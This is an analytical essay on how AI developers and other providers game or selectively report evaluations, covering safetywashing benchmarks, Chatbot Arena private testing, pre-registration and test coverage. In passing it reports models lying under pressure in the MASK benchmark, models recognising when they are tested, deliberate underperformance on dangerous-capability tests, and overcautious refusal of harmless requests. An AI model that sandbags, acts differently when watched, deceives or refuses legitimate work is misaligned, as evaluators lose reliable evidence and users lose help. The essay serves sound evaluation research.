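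Good systems gave the right answer 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy on a test. Every good system scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had learned from poor data and did well only on the test. A final group, with nine bad systems, saw both the accuracy and the quality of the data, so they could identify the one good system with certainty.

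The experiment's design determines the two columns of percentages in the table below. The last column shows the measured gain for participants who saw the accuracy label over those who saw only names.

| Bad systems in ten | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from a random system with high test accuracy | Extra right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 1.2 |
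| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The accuracy label didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them avoid bad systems when they did. It stopped helping when nearly every system was bad. With nine bad systems, three of the four with high test accuracy were bad, so even a careful reader of the labels would usually pick a bad one. Earlier studies suggest that people get about 55% of these decisions right unaided, so participants in this group would have done better to ignore the AI systems, but many kept using them.

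Participants who saw both labels got about three more answers in ten right than those who saw only names. They could see which system was right 90% of the time, yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions. Even with good information, people can trust AI too little or too much, so low adoption doesn't prove that buyers lack facts.

The sellers in this experiment were simulated and couldn't respond to the labels, but real developers can. Suppose six of the ten systems are bad and their developers learn to do better on the accuracy test, so that four of them score highly instead of two. The high scorers are now four good systems and four bad ones. A buyer who picks one of these at random gets the right answer 52.5% of the time, down from 65% and slightly worse than unaided judgement, even though every label is still true.

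### Restaurant kitchens and heart surgery

Two public grading schemes in the United States show how providers respond when a grade affects their business. Neither was randomised, but each covered only some providers or began at different times for different providers, so researchers could make comparisons.

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months, the county began giving every restaurant a card after its hygiene inspection: A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for the 80s, C for the 70s, and the score itself for anything lower. Many cities in the county required restaurants to display the card in the window, while others let restaurants choose for a time. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

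Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before grade cards were introduced. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A, hardly changed at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. After allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated them, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie warn against treating this small difference as support for unravelling, since restaurants with a choice may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003.

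Higher scores might mean cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors. To tell these apart, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, and estimated that the cards had cut them by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed this in 2019, pointing out that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. They also found similar falls in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. So even in this celebrated case of public grading, the evidence that the cards changed scores and revenue is much better than the evidence that they made anyone healthier.

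In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of individual hospitals and surgeons for heart bypass surgery. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* describes the dispute over such report cards. Supporters expected them to help patients find the best surgeons and push the others to improve, while sceptics feared surgeons would turn away the sickest patients.

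*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly patients and found that report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals but also led providers to select their patients. According to the University of Bristol's summary, the main effect was that hospitals did fewer bypass operations on severely ill people and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, care cost more and sicker patients in particular did worse, at least in the short run.

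Suppose a hospital operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20% die. Turning away the very sick patients lowers its published death rate from 3.8% to 2%. But if 35% of those patients die without the operation, total deaths among the same 100 people rise from 3.8 to 5.3 on average. Adjusting published rates for the severity of patients' illness helps, but only to the extent that the adjustment accounts for the risks surgeons can see.

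According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), research including later work by Chen and Meinecke finds that both patient selection and improvements in quality appear when report cards are public. The same pressure to score well can make a poor surgeon improve and a good surgeon avoid difficult cases.

The two schemes differed mostly in what the provider could control. A restaurant couldn't choose which part of the kitchen the inspector looked at, and didn't know when the inspector would come. The cheapest way to score better was often to fix the fridge or get rid of the cockroaches, which is what the county wanted. A surgeon could improve a score by choosing patients, without getting any better at surgery. The restaurant scheme also needed many inspections, about 75,000 in 2003 by the Transparency Policy Project's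 count.

Leslie recognised these limits, warning in a 2005 Stanford GSB article that health insurers graded in the same way might aim for the best grade even if its criteria were wrong for them.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

AI developers have some of the same freedom as surgeons. A developer whose model must not help anyone make a biological weapon could train it to refuse every question about viruses. The model would do very well on a test that counts dangerous answers, but doctors and students would lose a useful tool. The developer could also offer a risky capability through a product that the test doesn't cover, much as hospitals moved patients to treatments that weren't on the report cards. A grading scheme could counter the first tactic by also scoring helpful answers to harmless questions, and the second by covering every product that uses the model.

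In one respect, AI should be easier to audit than a factory. Pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor and a back-checker can honestly get different readings. A second evaluator with access to the same version of a model can repeat a test under the same conditions, thousands of times if necessary, and estimate how much of any disagreement is due to chance. But the developer would have to grant that access, or a regulator would have to require it. Repeating a test also shows only whether the result was reported accurately. In Gujarat, the law had already settled which pollutants mattered and how much was too much, but nobody has settled those questions for most dangers from AI.

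The small number of leading AI developers probably makes the conflict of interest worse. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants a year, so it could usually have survived losing one client, yet auditors still falsified readings to keep clients happy. An evaluator with three large clients has far more to lose by offending one. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can protect quality better in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. This would suit AI, although it also gives the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly.

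Somebody also has to act on accurate reports. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones it was likely to punish. Honest audits of AI developers would probably have a similarly limited effect if insurers, buyers and regulators reacted only to extreme results.

A regulator could test these arrangements on AI developers by randomising individual tests. For each model, it could randomly assign half of the planned tests to an evaluator the developer had chosen and half to one paid from a central pool, then have a third party repeat a sample of both. With 50 tests per model and a dozen models a year, it would have 600 tests to compare, more than the number of plants in the Gujarat study, though tests of the same model would not be fully independent of one another. It would learn less by copying the Gujarat design and randomising whole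 developers, because there are so few of them. If it picked three of six developers at random for independently paid audits, those three would have the three most accurate reports one time in 20 even if the audits made no difference.

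## Choosing which AI safety tests to run and report

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which safety tests to run, how often to run them and which results to publish. Even if every published result is accurate, together they can make a model look safer than it is. The size of this bias depends on how many results the developer could choose from, and on whether it chose between runs, versions of the model or different tests.

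### The arithmetic of picking the best

On average, the best of ten results that differ only by noise is about 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. The figure is 1.16 for five results, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty, so the first few extra attempts raise the best result the most.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and each run of a test draws 200 requests at random from a large pool. The measured refusal rate will have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, between runs. A developer who does ten runs and publishes the best will report about 93.3%. The model will then appear to answer 6.7% of harmful requests instead of 10%, a third fewer, although the developer has said nothing false. With 2,000 requests per run, the best of ten would be about 91%, so larger tests reduce the exaggeration.

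Pass marks are easier to exploit, because a model with a 20% chance of passing each run has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

When the developer chooses between versions of a model, part of the gain is real. If the true refusal rates of ten versions also have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the same as the noise, the version with the best result will score about 4.6 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. If the developer tested that version again, its lead would fall, on average, to about 2.3 points.

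Choosing between different tests is harder to catch. A model that is average overall will do well on some tests, and if the developer publishes only those, anyone who reruns them will get the same results. The developer benefits most from choosing tests on which models improve without any safety work.

### Safety tests that reward capability

In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks a developer could do better on simply by building a more capable model, and then advertise the result as progress in safety. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

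They used 26 chat models, ranging from the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and repeated the analysis with 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and rescaled each one to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model:

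capabilities score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each v is that benchmark's weight. The result is much like an average, but gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate strong models from weak ones. This number captured 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, always counting a higher safety score as safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the order is identical and −100% if it is exactly reversed. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level is about as closely related to capability as another capability benchmark would be. The researchers counted any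 correlation under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, race and gender | 33.2% |
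| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (violations) | Avoiding unethical acts in text games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Several correlated just as closely with the computing power used in training (83.1% for TruthfulQA and 81.6% for ETHICS), so a developer could expect to raise those scores by paying for a longer training run. The low correlations are less certain than they look, because with 26 models, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in 20.

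The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. One measure of calibration, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, but another, the Brier score, had 95.5%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

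The Brier score is used as a measure of calibration, and lower scores are better. If a model is equally confident about every answer, its score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy times its error rate. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time but gives 99% confidence scores 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The second model scores better, even though it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated.

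Ren and colleagues also found developers reporting safety scores that correlate with capability. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for its ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric, although they have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

### What later studies found

The finding about capability has held up. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among recent leading models. Safety scores are harder to summarize in one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted statistical models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying trait explained 47% of the differences in ability between models, while three explained 77%. They named these three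 traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. A developer that publishes its model's refusal rate for harmful requests but not for harmless ones can therefore get credit for safety when it has only made the model more cautious about everything.

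In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. The benchmarks meant to measure ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, which agrees with Ren and colleagues. But the average difference in correlation was only 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so this is weaker evidence than the most striking rows of the table above.

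Individual benchmarks gave clearer results. Accuracy on BBQ was more like a reasoning score than a bias score, by a margin of 0.15. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that use another AI model to grade answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure.

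Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from knowledge, whereas TruthfulQA mixes the two. They asked each model neutral questions to find out what it took to be true, then pressured it to say otherwise, for example by having it write a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. A model counted as lying if it contradicted its earlier answers. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. In a separate test, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but were not consistently more honest. A developer that reported accuracy as honesty would have shown steady progress while its models may have been becoming less honest.

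The scoring rule can also mislead in tests of agents. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the benchmark's headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. The headline metric had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. The same answers can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether R-Judge measures capability, depending on which metric is reported.

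### How much the correlations prove

A test that tracks capability may still track safety. A medical assistant that knows more pharmacology will probably recommend fewer dangerous doses, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidental failures. An insurer that covers harm from wrong doses has good reason to reward such a model, whatever the cause of the improvement. The correlation undermines only the claim that the developer's safety work produced the improvement.

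However, capability also makes some dangers worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon. In the 2024 results, the models that did best on TruthfulQA tended to do worst on WMDP. A developer that publishes only its TruthfulQA results therefore reports a benefit of greater capability and leaves out a danger.

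Another objection is that safety work might explain the higher scores, because more capable models usually came out later, when developers knew more about safety training. Base models offer a partial check because they have had little or no safety training. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 69.7% with capability among base models, compared with 81.2% among chat models, so most of the relationship seems to exist without the safety work. Better safety training also can't explain why more capable models were more sycophantic.

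The objection is more convincing for WMDP. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a thousand WMDP questions, it refused 666 of them. WMDP counts a missing answer as missing knowledge, so a very capable model can now get a good safety score. The figure of −87.5% describes models from 2024 or earlier and may already be wrong for models that refuse such questions.

Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to test. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 40 models it was −0.16, although chance could account for the change. Two of their agent benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other in a group of seven models (−0.64) but not in a group of 18 (0.02). Desai and colleagues handled this better by repeating their analysis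 separately for models released before and after October 2024, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups.

Finally, a correlation with capability doesn't show whether a targeted method would improve a score. If 26 models all score between 48% and 52% on a benchmark, and chance moves each score by two points, their ranking is mostly luck and its correlation with capability will be near zero. A new training method might still raise the score to 90%. A high correlation doesn't rule out targeted improvement either, since it only describes how existing models differ. *The MASK Benchmark* reports an honesty score that did not rise in larger models but did rise with targeted methods. An instruction to be honest raised the honesty of the small model Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percentage points, and adjusting the internal workings of Llama-2-13B raised its honesty by 13.1.

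The correlations are therefore more useful for interpreting a published score than for deciding which benchmarks to drop. Buyers can use them to see which results a developer could probably have got just by making its model bigger.

### Private testing on a capability leaderboard

Researchers complained about flattering results before chatbots became popular. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) is a semi-humorous list of ways to produce them, and *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists 43 practices that fall short of fraud. These lists show what researchers can do, but not how often companies do it.

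The best evidence on how companies choose which results to report comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, and the resulting leaderboard has had a lot of influence on the press and the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main one.

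To see what a developer could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was just noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score exploits that noise. The margins were roughly ±21 points. If they are the usual 95% margins, the noise had a standard deviation of about ten points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

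LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report its result as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The 11 points imply a noise level of about five points, half that in the experiment with identical copies, which is plausible if the models had more votes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes a model has when its developer chooses it.

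LMArena also argued that private testing benefits users by helping developers find their best model. This is partly right too, since some of the leading version's advantage is real if the versions differ in quality. But that version may be best only at pleasing the site's voters. Private tests also gave developers more of the voters' questions, which they could use for training.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They disagreed about whether every developer had an equal chance to test privately, but LMArena didn't deny that developers could test several versions and publish the score of only one.

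### Thinner evidence about safety reports

Nobody has caught developers doing the same with safety tests on a similar scale. Chatbot Arena showed the private models to the public, so researchers could count them. But a developer can run safety tests entirely on its own computers, where outsiders can't see the runs it leaves out of its report.

Published reports show some questionable choices. Desai and colleagues checked which of their 56 benchmarks appeared in the release documents of recent commercial models. BBQ accuracy, the score that behaves more like a test of reasoning, was the only bias benchmark reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. The companies may have reported it because BBQ is well known and other companies report it, so the choice doesn't show that either company ran other bias tests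 and hid the results.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download, on Hugging Face. Three quarters of them had some safety-specific information, but it was often just a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. The amount of documentation depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to the model's popularity. If buyers were avoiding models whose developers disclosed little, popular models should have had better documentation.

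Academic safety research has similar gaps. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim and only one reported its results completely, though nine discussed their limitations in some detail. This is only a pilot, with one person marking the papers, but even a generous reading of the sample suggests that independent checks are uncommon.

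Some safety tests also tempt developers to make their models perform badly. A developer that wants the highest score on a leaderboard has to work for it, but when a test measures whether a model can help build a weapon, the developer looks better if the model fails. The developer can get that result by giving the model poor tools or stopping after a few half-hearted attempts, and the published score won't show how hard the developer tried.

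### Remedies for selective reporting

A developer could register its tests in advance, stating which model it will test, on what, how many times and with which metric. In Dye's model of disclosure, silence protects a firm because outsiders can't tell whether it has any evidence. A public register removes that doubt for every test it lists.

Even an informal written plan lets readers check results against predictions. Before testing more models, Wang and colleagues predicted in writing that the correlation of −0.44 would move to between −0.20 and 0.25, and that its margin of error would exclude −0.44. The new correlation, −0.16, was in the predicted range, but its margin of error still included −0.44, so half the prediction failed. They call the whole analysis exploratory because nobody independently recorded the date of their notes and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

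AI developers can get around registration more easily than drug companies can. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients, so a company would struggle to run one in secret first, but a developer can run a benchmark overnight and register it the next morning. Registration would work better if the developer had to file its plan before it finished training the model, or if an outside evaluator kept the questions secret. Even then, a developer could still register only the tests it expects to pass.

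Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every version, including private ones, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. This would end best-of-many reporting on the site. LMArena agreed only to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes, if its developer tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes remove the luck from the chosen model's score, but the developer still doesn't have to reveal the scores of the versions it rejected.

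Compulsory publication has a more serious drawback for safety tests, because a developer that must publish every alarming result may look for fewer of them. It might be better for developers to give the full record to a regulator or evaluator in confidence and publish only the number of runs, the average and the range. Readers could then correct for a hand-picked score without punishing the developer that tested most thoroughly.

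Unlike new votes, random checks could deal with developers choosing between tests. Suppose a developer publishes good results from 16 of 20 recognised safety tests and leaves out four bad ones. An evaluator who picks three of the 20 tests at random has a 51% chance of including at least one of the four omitted tests, and picking five raises the chance to 72%. The back-checks in Gujarat also covered only a sample of the readings.

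Checking may be inexpensive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of their benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97% to 99%. Their method can also help an evaluator notice when a company has swapped in a different model. It caught at least 80% of the cases where they had told a model to behave more cautiously on only part of a test, while wrongly flagging about 10% of normal models. However, these instructions were simple, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

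Fixed reporting templates would expose omissions, because a blank field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that covers which other models influenced a model, how its developer trained it to behave and how it performed in safety tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting which version of a model researchers tested and how they tried to bring out its abilities. That would help with dangerous-capability tests, where a weak attempt to bring out those abilities makes the model look safe.

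A template's usefulness depends on which tests it includes. One that asked for BBQ accuracy would lead every developer to report a reasoning score as evidence of fairness. A more useful template would ask for refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests, and for each benchmark's correlation with capability, which Ren and colleagues want the creators of new safety tests to report. Developers would still train their models to do well on the listed tests, so an evaluator would need to keep some of its tests off the list.

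## AI tests that cover too few conditions

A developer could publish every test and result, and buyers could still badly underestimate how often its system will fail. Test results measure the system's performance on the test distribution, the range of inputs and situations the tests came from. They are a much weaker guide to how the system performs when customers use it in other situations.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

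Suppose a coding agent completes 3,000 test jobs without wrongly deleting a file. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If each job independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians turn this into an upper limit by finding the failure rate, U, at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

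For 3,000 jobs, U is about 0.1%. An agent that fails more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same limit for software that reads financial documents, and calculates that a 0.1% limit requires 2,995 error-free cases. The argument is old in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no complications doesn't mean there is no risk.

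Many public AI safety tests are too small to show that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than one prompt in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers, 299 prompts are enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, and seven of the eight sets have that many. Developers could easily publish the upper limit beside the score. For example, no harmful answers to 520 prompts would put the rate below 0.57% at the same confidence level.

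The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. If a developer writes 100 prompts and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 tests, but the model may treat all 30 versions of a prompt alike. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests count as only 100, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Even 3,000 independent tests cover only the conditions they came from. Suppose 5% of customers' jobs fall outside those conditions, perhaps because they involve an unusual file system, and the agent fails on 4% of them. The overall failure rate is then

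0.95 × (rate inside) + 0.05 × 4%

which is at least 0.2% even if the agent never fails inside the tested conditions. Over a million jobs, that is at least 2,000 failures, while a buyer who applied the 0.1% limit to all of them would expect no more than 1,000. Running 300,000 more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the 0.2% comes entirely from jobs that the tests leave out. By contrast, 3,000 jobs drawn at random from real use would include about 150 of the unusual ones, and would almost certainly (99.8%) reveal at least one failure.

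A buyer who knows nothing about the untested 5% has to allow for the agent failing on all of it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) generalizes this limit. If the probability of any set of cases differs by at most τ (tau) between testing and real use, the error in the estimated risk is at most τ times the largest possible loss. In the example, τ is 5%. The formula is only useful to someone who knows τ, and a developer that has never studied how customers use its system doesn't know it.

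### Operating conditions

Limiting the conditions in which a system is used can be good engineering. A self-driving car that fails only on winding roads is still useful, because its passengers can avoid them. Zhou and colleagues use the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which people can predict that a system will work. For a car, the relevant conditions include the road, the weather and the traffic.

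In the formal definition, the envelope is the largest part of the range of uses in which the system's average performance is at least a chosen level, ω (omega), and the average error in forecasting that performance is at most another chosen level, σ (sigma). Without the performance requirement, a system that always fails would have an unlimited envelope, since everyone could forecast its failures.

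A developer can lower the forecasting error by leaving out hard cases. Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 99% of jobs that would take a human expert less than an hour and on 50% of longer ones, and that half of all jobs are long. A forecaster who knows these success rates and the length of each job will have an average squared error of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 on short jobs and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on long ones, or 0.13 overall. If the developer tests only short jobs, the error falls from 0.13 to 0.0099, and the agent looks 13 times more predictable even though it hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing a similar pattern in real agents, whose success on software and cybersecurity tasks fell steadily as the time a human expert would need increased.

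### Restricting the test or restricting the use

This is misleading only if the product accepts long jobs. In that case, half of customers' jobs are long, the agent fails at about half of those, and the report doesn't disclose this. If the product rejects long jobs, customers get the agent that the report describes.

Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had versions of GPT-3, an early language model, put messy data into a standard format. The researchers also trained a small second model to predict which tasks GPT-3 would get wrong, and rejected any task with a predicted chance of success below 1%. Rejecting those tasks raised the share of right answers from 55.2% to 69.2%.

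Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-3 would have got 552 right and 448 wrong. The filter removed about 206 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, leaving 544 right answers out of 786, or 69.2%. A developer that sells the model with the filter can honestly advertise that figure. A developer that uses the filter only to choose its test questions can publish the same figure, but 55.2% of the answers its customers get will be right.

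Some developers fall in between because they state limits on use but don't enforce them. A company might say in its terms of use that a chatbot isn't for medical advice while knowing that many people ask it about their symptoms. The statement may help the company in court, but the tests represent actual use only if people obey it.

Users are also poor at working out the limits for themselves. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which Zhou and colleagues summarise, people trusted an AI system too much after it answered one hard question and too little after it failed an easy one. The average squared error of their forecasts was about 0.25, the same as if they had given every answer a 50% chance of being right. A well-calibrated forecaster would have scored 0.15. A restriction is therefore more reliable when the product enforces it than when customers have to remember it.

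### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

For decades, European car regulators rewarded good results on a narrow test. Until 2017, a new car model had to pass a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and at a mild temperature. Under the Euro 6 standard, a diesel car could emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in this test. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, published on-road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, which emitted about seven times the limit on average.

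The same organisation compared cars' official carbon dioxide figures with emissions calculated from the fuel use that drivers recorded. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and 39% above it for those sold in 2017. The laboratory test hardly changed in that time, but governments increasingly based car taxes and manufacturers' targets on its results. Manufacturers responded partly with technology that saved more fuel in the test than on the road. For example, systems that switch off the engine when the car stops did especially well because the car stood still for about a quarter of the test.

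From September 2017, new models also had to pass a pollution test on ordinary roads, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. Regulators at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and cut this to 1.43 times for new models from 2020. In later roadside measurements, diesel cars approved under the road test emitted much less than earlier Euro 6 diesels. The road test is also limited, for example to certain temperatures and altitudes, but it covers far more of normal driving than the laboratory test did.

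Official fuel figures come from a new laboratory test, not the road test. The laboratory test was introduced in the same year and has faster and more varied driving. In 2024 the European Commission reported data from fuel meters in cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their official figures, so the gap had narrowed. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, largely because those figures assumed that drivers would charge the batteries far more often than they did. The laboratory test may have measured each hybrid accurately with a full battery and with an empty one, but regulators combined the two results using the wrong weights.

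Volkswagen did more than exploit a narrow test. Its engineers installed software that recognised the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted, a fraud that American regulators exposed in 2015. AI models can recognise tests even when their developers are honest. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the UK AI Security Institute's October post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that newer models more often say they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

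### How well AI tests represent real use

The zero-failure calculation applies to real use only if the tests are a random sample of it. Few AI benchmarks come close to meeting this condition. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks. Another 12.3% used only data that were easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation.

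A test made up of convenient questions can leave out entire kinds of problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, for which examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

Only 53.4% of the articles in the review gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review covers published academic benchmarks, so developers' private tests may be better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises another review, for the European Commission's research centre, which found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor incentives and the risk of gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a benchmark can give the same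 score every time while consistently missing part of what it should measure. An outsider may mistake a steady score for evidence of broad coverage.

Reused questions may also have leaked into the data on which developers trained their models. In Bean and colleagues' review, 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some of their material from earlier benchmarks. If a model would get 60% of new questions right but memorized the answers to 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions during training, it will score 72%. Leakage narrows a test, because part of it covers only questions the model was trained on, and users will seldom ask those.

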